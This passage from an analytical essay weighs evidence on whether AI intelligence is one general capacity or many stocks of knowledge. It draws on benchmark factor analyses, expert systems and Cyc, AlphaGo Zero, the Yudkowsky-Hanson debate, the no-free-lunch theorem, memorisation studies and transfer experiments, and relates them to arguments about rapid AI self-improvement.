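C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation would give GPT-4 a score of 23% and GPT-5 88%.

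Ho and colleagues estimated all these quantities together from 1,324 scores. The scores covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For simplicity, they assumed that one number can represent a model's capabilities, though they say this is "of course not the case".

The equation would produce a number for each model whether or not models had a single general capacity, so the existence of the index is not evidence of one. How well that number predicts scores is more informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Similarly, g predicts outcomes beyond the tests, though two quantities that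 both rise year after year will correlate anyway.

Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies aim for different things.

Other researchers analyse the same kind of table and report several abilities. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summaries, conversation and ethical judgement, and summarised the results as eight skills. Two models with almost identical ratings from human users had quite different skill profiles. This is a good reason not to choose a model by its overall rating, but weak evidence against a general factor. The method could not have placed a general ability above the eight skills, because it kept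 enough factors to cover 85% of the variance and assumed that the skills do not correlate with one another.

Kearns challenges the general factor more directly. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. But scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. When Kearns allowed for this shape and for model size, the dominant factor split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and reading dates, and it improves in fairly small models. The third covers tasks that require keeping track of many steps, and it appears mostly in the largest models.

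Kearns says that including model size in the analysis shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. However, almost the same three factors appeared when the analysis allowed for the S-shaped curve but left size out, so it was allowing for the curve that split the dominant factor. Kearns also let the factors correlate, and all three rise with size, so there could still be a general factor above them. The results are consistent with one change, making models larger, producing different skills at different points.

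### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac give their factor the neutral name "artificial general ability" rather than calling it intelligence, partly because their tests were all verbal and partly because Gignac and another colleague had defined intelligence as the capacity to complete new tasks. A model that has read much of the internet may have met most kinds of question before, in which case a high score shows achievement, like that of a well-prepared student. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, although Krakauer reports that they settled on achievement.

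The distinction matters because achievement can consist of many separate stocks of knowledge, such as lists of memorised answers. To decide between the two, researchers need tasks that training did not prepare the models for.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a set of matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Psychologists regard such puzzles as good tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models' scores barely correlated with their average on ordinary benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). The openly available Qwen3-VL-235B solved about 49% and GPT-5 only 28%. People average 81%, and guessing would give about 13%.

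This is only weak evidence against a general factor in models, even though puzzles of this kind are the best test of reasoning in people. The puzzles seem unrelated to the factor, but with only ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The best models also matched or beat people when similar puzzles came as text, so the picture versions probably tested how well the models could see, which in 2025 was partly separate from how well they could reason.

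### What a strong factor implies for self-improvement

Chalmers's version of the argument requires a capacity that machines can amplify, such as programming ability, and other capacities that loosely track it. Studies of models partly support the second requirement. In the data from Haznitrama and colleagues, two programming benchmarks correlate with the general factor at 0.93 and 0.92, and a benchmark of graduate-level science does so at 0.94. If the tests share nothing but this factor, programming and science scores would correlate at about 0.87. A critic who expects machines to become far better programmers while staying poor at science would need to explain these correlations, at least for scientific questions with known answers.

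The record covers finished models, though, and developers had changed their size, training text and training methods all at once. An AI that improved only how models learn to program might produce models that are better at programming and nothing else. To find out, researchers need to train a model in one domain and test it in another.

Correlations also don't show how fast models are improving. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting the average from every score, so the result is the same whether the average is rising quickly or hardly at all. If each generation of models gained half as much as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the general factor could stay just as strong while progress came to a halt.

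The factor also covers only what the benchmarks test, and benchmarks tend to use tasks that can be scored quickly. None of the ten in the 2026 study involves running a laboratory or building a factory, so a model's score on the factor is a poor guide to whether it could do either.

Even a weak factor would not have ruled out a general method of learning. Nearly all these models use the same basic design and learn mainly by predicting text, and factor analysis does not detect what its subjects have in common, whether they are models or people.

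## General methods and stored knowledge in the history of AI

Some AI researchers have tried to build a general method directly, while others have filled their programs with knowledge. These programs have an advantage over correlations between scores as a test of the two views of intelligence, because the builders of most of these programs could list what they had put in.

### General Problem Solver and the expert systems

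In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called General Problem Solver, or GPS. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and searched for an action that reduces differences of that kind. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start, so the parent first needs to get a working battery, and to do that needs to find a repair shop that sells one.

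GPS's method was not specific to any subject. For each problem, users had to supply the possible situations, the permitted actions and usually a table of which actions reduce which differences. The same program could then prove theorems in logic, do some integrals and solve the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. By 1969 it had solved eleven kinds of problem, all of them small. If ten actions are possible at every step and a solution takes twelve steps, there are a trillion sequences to consider, and the table only sometimes points to the right action. GPS was general in that one method served many domains, but it did not perform well in any of them.

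The next generation of programs started from knowledge of a particular field. In 1965 a group at Stanford that included the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began building DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments it breaks into. Twenty carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can join in 366,319 ways, so trying every structure is hopeless for all but small molecules. The group gave DENDRAL chemists' rules about which bonds tend to break and which structures are unstable, and these eliminated most candidates early. For some families of molecules, DENDRAL rivalled expert chemists.

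MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It had several hundred if-then rules and a simple engine that worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the rules that would support it. In a blind test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable. For five members of Stanford's medical faculty, the figure ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

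MYCIN's builders later removed its medical rules and kept the engine, which could diagnose nothing on its own. When they added rules about lung function, it became a working expert system for lung disease. Both systems used the same general engine, so all the difference in competence came from the rules, much as the many-stocks view predicts.

MYCIN's competence was also very narrow. The AI researcher John McCarthy pointed out that if a doctor told MYCIN about a patient with cholera, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the illness first.

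### Cyc

Lenat came to believe that programs had too little knowledge partly because he had watched a general method stop making progress. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 began with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture with some help from Lenat, who picked out and named the interesting results. It then ran out of promising things to try, as did its successor, Eurisko.

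In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the general lesson that a program must know a great deal about the world it works in to do a complex task well. They called this the Knowledge Principle. Their Breadth Hypothesis added that, in unexpected situations, a program must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects. A program with that breadth would know, for example, that people can die before a treatment ends.

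Lenat had begun to build such a program, Cyc, in 1984. His team wrote down by hand what textbooks and encyclopedias leave out because readers already know it. Lenat (1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. An inference engine would combine such statements to draw new conclusions. In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. After that, he expected Cyc to learn for itself, even by running its own experiments.

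In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu reports that the team produced 30 million rules over 40 years, with 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work. The effort matched Lenat's higher estimate, and the number of rules was 120 times his minimum number of entries, although the two counts may not use the same unit. Liu finds no evidence that general intelligence resulted. This is partly because Lenat's company was secretive, publishing little and never entering Cyc in public benchmarks.

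Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the knowledge that people who sit together know each other. But even after thirty years of collecting common sense, the company's staff still had to interview experts and enter their specialist knowledge by hand for each new use.

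Cyc also faced a technical difficulty. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) acknowledge that drawing conclusions is much too slow in a logical language that can express anything people say in English. They say that Cyc overcame this, but outsiders can hardly check.

Cyc's failure is strong evidence against one version of the many-stocks view, in which hand-written facts and a logic engine are enough for intelligence. It is only weak evidence against the importance of knowledge in general, because people may know far more about everyday things, such as tables and peanut butter, than they can put into sentences. The psychologist Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author in 2023, still thinks Cyc's aim was right. He writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", though not necessarily in Lenat's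 way.

### Sutton's argument for computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same decades. He argues that general methods that use growing amounts of computation eventually prove the most effective, by a large margin. In his account, researchers build in what they know about a subject, which helps at first and is personally satisfying, but then progress levels off and someone overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale.

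Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. Deep Blue relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to programs that used statistics and did more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges and cylinders, whereas later ones learn what to look for.

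Sutton chose these four cases and did not count cases against his view. All four offer either a perfect simulator or a large supply of recordings or pictures, and in all four it is fairly easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. GPS was a general method that lost to stored knowledge, but it ran on tiny computers and could not learn, so Sutton could fairly say that it lacked what his argument requires and is not a counterexample.

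Half of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports the view that intelligence consists of many stocks of knowledge, though people often cite the essay in support of simple, general intelligence. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is close to how Hanson describes a city. Sutton advises building in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. A finished system would then be full of detail that nobody had written by hand, and the speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how fast the method could collect it.

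Sutton gives the falling price of computation as the ultimate reason general methods work best. If he is right, an AI that rewrites its own code but has no additional hardware might gain less than Yudkowsky expects.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The best-known test of whether a program needs human knowledge came from Go, a board game that experts had studied for centuries. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, then described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

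AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and produces two things. One is a probability p for each possible move, and the other is an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, a search explores 1,600 continuations, concentrating on those the network rates highly, and arrives at a better set of probabilities, π. When the game ends, its result z is either 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

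(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second shrinks as its first guesses come closer to what the search found. A further small term discourages large parameters. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability and the search raises that to 60%. Training pushes the network's figure up, so the next search starts from a better guess and can spend its 1,600 tries looking further ahead. That search then gives the network a better target, and the cycle repeats.

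After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 to 0 under the time limits of the 2016 match. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games and hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60 to 0.

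Silver and colleagues directly compared learning from human data with learning from self-play. They trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, but AlphaGo Zero beat it at Go within the first day of training. The human data gave the network an early advantage but seems to have limited how well it could eventually play.

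They also measured the effect of two changes to the network's design that involved no knowledge of Go. One was borrowed from image recognition, and the other merged two networks into one. Each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a player with a 600-point lead should win about 97% of games.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky counted this result as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to argue that accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains in AI. Yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of opening sequences and tactics, and the program got better. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on specialised components from many other companies, but AlphaGo Zero was a simple program from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had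 also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, even though no program was improving its own code.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. But people also had the full rules of Go and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He argued that anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must now assume that the outside world contains facts that are hard to learn even for a very fast thinker.

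Hanson replied that programmers already have many simple tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. For most real problems, programmers combine simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complications is most of the work. He had claimed that simple tools would not be enough, not that all of them were already known, so finding another was little evidence either way. He still thought the question was whether one small system could beat the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

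Hanson is right about the breadth, but the result seems to be more than "little evidence". Earlier Go programs were the kind of complicated combination he describes, with hand-made features and rules of thumb. A simpler program played better and replaced them, so in at least one case the complexity turned out to be unnecessary.

But others had drawn similar lessons from games before. In a 2016 discussion of the first *AlphaGo*, one commenter noted that people could have made the same inference when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess. At that time, search seemed to be the foundation of intelligence, with the rest a matter of engineering.

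### How far the result extends beyond Go

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero was given. It had the exact rules, which let it work out the result of any sequence of moves, and a scoring rule that settled every finished game. Its network's structure matched the grid of the board, and its training used the fact that a rotated position is equivalent to the original. This is far less than a human master knows, but the rules and scoring gave the program a perfect model of the only environment it acted in.

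The rules of Go also let AlphaGo Zero generate training data quickly by playing against itself. If a game averages 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move come to about 12 years of play. To fit that into three days, DeepMind would have had to run roughly 1,500 games at once. Go allows this because every copy of the game behaves identically and losing does no damage. If each trial were instead a laboratory experiment that took a day, and a company could run 1,500 at a time, the same number of trials would take about nine years, however fast the program ran between them.

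Later in 2017 DeepMind used almost the same algorithm for chess and shogi, and within a day of training it beat the best existing programs at both. The learning method was therefore general across board games, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the Go network could not play chess.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, and their first example was protein folding. DeepMind made a breakthrough in protein folding with AlphaFold, which learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, rather than by playing against itself. Its designers also adapted the network to this task. No simulator could easily check whether a predicted shape was right, so DeepMind needed the stock of knowledge that other people had built up.

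AlphaGo Zero therefore supports Yudkowsky's view most clearly in domains where a computer can check answers by itself. Besides games, these include formal mathematics, where a computer can check proofs, and programming, where it can run code against tests. Programming matters for self-improvement because an AI that improves AI has to write code.

### What language models give each side

In the discussion after Hanson's reply, someone asked what would count as evidence for a local explosion. One answer was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this kind of evidence would matter most.

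The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. A simple design with a lot of computation beat many specialised programs. Before language models, translation programs and medical programs had little in common. The same kind of training, predicting the next piece of text, now produces a system that can translate, write code and discuss contract law, and nobody has to design a separate module for each.

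GPT-3 used nearly the same design as GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The record therefore favours Yudkowsky if "complexity" refers to what engineers have to write, but is closer to what Hanson expected if it refers to what the finished system contains.

The knowledge in a language model also comes from people. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read them. AlphaGo Zero improved when DeepMind removed the human games from its training, but a language model trained without human writing would know nothing about contract law. In that respect language models are closer to Lenat's plan than to AlphaGo Zero, except that they learned their knowledge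 from text and no one had to write it down as rules.

Developers now often combine the two approaches. After a model has learned from text, they give it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This second stage resembles self-play, but the model starts it with a vast stock of human knowledge. How much of the model's skill depends on that stock is an empirical question.

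One project can now buy or collect much of this knowledge at once, which may be the most important difference from Hanson's picture for a local explosion. But its rivals can get the same text, and no project can get from text what people never wrote down.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method is better than any other. Suppose a method tries m different inputs of an unknown function f and records the outputs. For any two methods A and B, and any possible record of outputs,

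Σ P(record | f, m, A) = Σ P(record | f, m, B)

where the sum runs over every possible function and gives each the same weight. Neither method may try the same input twice. Wolpert proved a similar result for methods that learn from examples.

You can easily check the learning version by hand with three closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, which gives eight possible arrangements. A learner opens the first box and guesses what is in the second. A learner that always guesses a match is right in four of the eight arrangements, and so is one that always guesses the opposite. No rule does better, because all the arrangements count equally and the first box carries no information about the second.

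If the only arrangements that occur are 000 and 111, the first learner is always right and the second is always wrong. The theorem still holds, but the average it describes no longer matters for guessing.

Nearly all possible functions have outputs as patternless as a list of coin tosses. Fewer than one in a thousand functions of a given size have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of their outputs. But the problems people care about come from a world with patterns, where objects persist, nearby places have similar weather and the same physics applies everywhere. A method that exploits such patterns can beat its rivals on almost every problem anyone will ever meet, and do worse only on patternless functions.

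The theorem implies that every successful learner makes assumptions about its problems. It does not imply that those assumptions must be narrow, that specialists beat generalists at real tasks, or that one system cannot be better than people at everything people do. It also has no bearing on how quickly an AI could improve itself.

### LeCun, Hassabis and adaptability

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his reasons and a reply by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. His main example is chess, which he says people are bad at because they lack the memory and speed to explore many lines of play.

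Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

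In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun himself, defend his side of the argument. They reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The same is true of anything that could exist, and most of the problems people can't handle are like predicting coin tosses, which nobody wants solved. This is therefore a good argument against universal intelligence, but Hassabis had not claimed that people have it.

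The argument from Turing machines is weak in a different way. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer could compute anything computable, yet nobody calls it intelligent. A learner that was general only in this sense might need a thousand years for each new skill, which would be consistent with the many-stocks view. Hassabis's remark about hunter-gatherers is much stronger, because it concerns what people with limited time and memory have done outside the conditions their brains evolved for. How much of that achievement is due to individual brains and how much to accumulated culture is a separate question.

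Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that claim true generality. They describe it as showing that no single algorithm works best for every problem, but omit that the theorem averages performance over all possible problems. They then restate it to say that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This does not follow from the theorem, and it assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. If two tasks share 80% of what a system has to learn, learning both takes 1.2 times the effort of learning one, rather than twice. The two views disagree about how much real tasks share.

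Goldfeder and colleagues' other evidence is more useful. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer, and AlphaFold shows how much a system can gain by concentrating on one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's argument and say it does not conflict with theirs, because a system may need less and less human knowledge about proteins and still benefit from working only on proteins. That distinction seems right, but it applies less neatly to an AI that can use other programs, since it can run AlphaFold when it needs a protein structure, just as a biologist does.

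In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. The advantage of this measure is that it aims to capture the ability to learn rather than achievement. It still requires a list of tasks, contrary to their hope, because learning speed depends on which tasks are tested and how closely those tasks resemble the training data. They also leave open which tasks count as useful.

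The change of terms gives little reason to worry less about an intelligence explosion. People can design AI systems, so a system that met this definition could learn to do it better than they can, which is all that the early steps of Good's argument require. However, Goldfeder and colleagues expect such a system to combine many different models, and building and adapting them might slow a single project down. The system would also learn faster in some fields than in others. Three days was enough for Go, but a program that learns from crop trials has to wait for the crops to grow.

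## Whether reasoning can be separated from knowledge in language models

A language model gets its knowledge and much of its ability to reason from the same text, so it is hard to tell how far one depends on the other. If a developer could improve the reasoning alone and then apply it in any field by supplying the relevant facts, the single-capacity view would be roughly right about these models. But if good reasoning about chemistry depends on already knowing a lot of chemistry, a model would need a separate stock of knowledge for each field.

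### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce that skill. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well. If one needed a million practice games and the other a thousand, the second is more intelligent by this definition.

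AlphaGo Zero looks less impressive when judged by how many games it needed to learn Go. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, and AlphaGo Zero played about 45 times as many in three days. But it could generate games quickly by playing itself, so the inefficiency hardly mattered.

Efficiency is also harder to measure than to define. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use abstract puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for such puzzles rather than general intelligence. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles, in which case the tests measure skill rather than efficiency.

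Chollet's distinction differs slightly from the one between reasoning and knowledge, because knowledge can make learning more efficient. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Italian faster than an equally clever person who speaks only Japanese.

### How much a model can store

Researchers measure the stock of knowledge in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely answers, and choosing one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

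Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could not work out one from another and had to store them all. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, a biography contains this much information, not counting the name:

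log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits

After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. After training on each fact 100 times, they stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes), enough for 300 million of these biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This would mean that those roughly 20 billion words contain an average of less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they did not measure.

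Ordinary training text is much less favourable. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, the models' capacity to store useful facts they had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. As they added more strings, the amount a model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a similar experiment with random labels.

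| Experiment | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 1.75 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 presentations | 1 | 0.9 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 3.2 gigabytes |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 0.7 gigabytes |

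The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, so no single constant seems to hold for every kind of model and material. The last two rows are also bold extrapolations, because the models that Morris and colleagues filled with random strings had at most 20 million parameters.

All these experiments counted only isolated items as knowledge. Most of what a chemist or engineer knows is connected, and connected knowledge can take far less space to store. A table of every product up to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million entries, but the method of long multiplication fits on a page and can produce any of them.

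Morris and colleagues saw something similar when they switched to real text. Their models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less of each passage and began to learn reusable patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, it has room for about one bit per 520 tokens. It cannot keep most of what it reads, and one theory is that this forces it to generalise. On that theory, a model learns general methods by compressing a huge stock of particulars, but it does not necessarily have to keep those particulars afterwards.

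### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

Most benchmark questions require both knowledge and reasoning, so an overall score cannot separate them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions from 0 to 5 and above on 18 scales, five of which measure how much knowledge a question demands. For example, if Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, the question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

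OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed fairly well with the consensus of five people. To score a model on one scale, Zhou and colleagues used only questions that rated no higher on any other scale. The model's score is the level of demand at which it gets half of these questions right. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

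Across 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on size, with smaller models scoring lower. Scores for logical and quantitative reasoning were clearly higher in reasoning models, even in one with only 7 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 69.8% of all the questions correctly, compared with 68.3% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which is not a reasoning model.

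This is good evidence that a small model can reason well without a large stock of facts, but weaker evidence that a model could learn to reason without one. DeepSeek made the small reasoning models by "distillation", training them on the written reasoning of a much larger model that had learned from a vast amount of text. They were also built on a different family of models from the Llamas, so the two groups differed in more than size and written reasoning.

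Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, shows the gap between reasoning and knowledge. In Microsoft's own tests, it solved about 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 75% for the much more knowledgeable GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it got 3% right and GPT-4o got 39%, partly because Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions when it was unsure.

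In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) compared how knowledge and reasoning have changed. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as the year a bridge opened, and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Among 93 models with published sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

Other researchers have estimated that models' capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. In Li's data, doubling a model's parameters adds about 4.5 points. If the estimate applied to facts, a model of fixed size should gain that much every three and a half months, or 1.3 points a month. The actual gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the same period, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level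 science questions.

The contrast is probably real, but both numbers need some correction. Li counts refusals as failures, and some newer models refuse more often, which could hide a small gain in knowledge. The GPQA scores came from the developers, who have an incentive to train for well-known benchmarks.

GPQA questions also require a good deal of scientific knowledge, so the gains on them cannot come from better reasoning alone. Small models seem to have become better at storing or using the knowledge that science questions need, but they still have no room for obscure facts such as the opening dates of little-known bridges. This supports the single-capacity view, since an AI that designs other AIs probably doesn't need such facts.

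### Whether training in one field helps in another

If reasoning is one capacity, training it on mathematics should improve it in other subjects. In humans, brain training and chess lessons mostly fail to produce this kind of transfer, but language models allow cleaner experiments because a researcher can copy a model, train only the copy, and give both the same tests. The studies here mostly use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

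Training a language model on mathematics often improves its programming, and the reverse is also true. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found both effects, with training on programming raising the model's scores on a mathematics competition. Based on a problem-by-problem comparison of results, the paper attributes this to better reasoning, such as more accurate use of earlier steps, rather than to algebra and counting the model may have learned from programming problems.

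Mathematics and programming also call for similar kinds of thinking. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) sorted the steps in models' written reasoning by type and compared the mix of types between subjects using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-heavy tasks, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge-heavy tasks. A model trained on programming has therefore had less practice at the steps that knowledge-heavy tasks need.

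But the effect is unreliable even between mathematics and programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) used 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and found that mathematics training improved performance on puzzles but often made programming worse. Programming training improved performance on most other tests for a model that could already follow instructions. It could harm the base model, which had learned only to predict text, partly because that model began to give answers in a format the scoring program could not read.

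A loss of that kind is not evidence about reasoning, and some gains may be just as uninformative. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on some tasks in a category and tested them on others in the same category. The gains ranged from 6.3% in arithmetic to 11.7% in algebra, but the evaluation sets had only 50 problems, and some of the early improvement in training came from learning the required format.

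Transfer is less consistent across a wider range of subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covered six. Mathematics, programming and science improved when the model trained on other subjects, whereas logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. The paper's explanation is that models have already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that reinforcement learning draws out what they learned. It cites work in which a model's mathematics improved even with spurious rewards, which do not reliably track correct answers and so could hardly have taught the model any new mathematics.

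This explanation weakens the case for separating reasoning from knowledge, because it implies that general training in reasoning helps most in subjects the model already knows a lot about. Someone who holds the single-capacity view can reply that the reading itself taught a general skill, which the logic puzzles and tables happened not to bring out. The experiments do not decide between these explanations.

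The training method also affects whether learning mathematics improves a model's other abilities. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that were strong at mathematics and found that only some carried their gains into other subjects. In its controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B, gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems transferred well, but training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it forget other abilities. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) trained two Qwen models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics using several kinds of reinforcement learning, and the models kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming.

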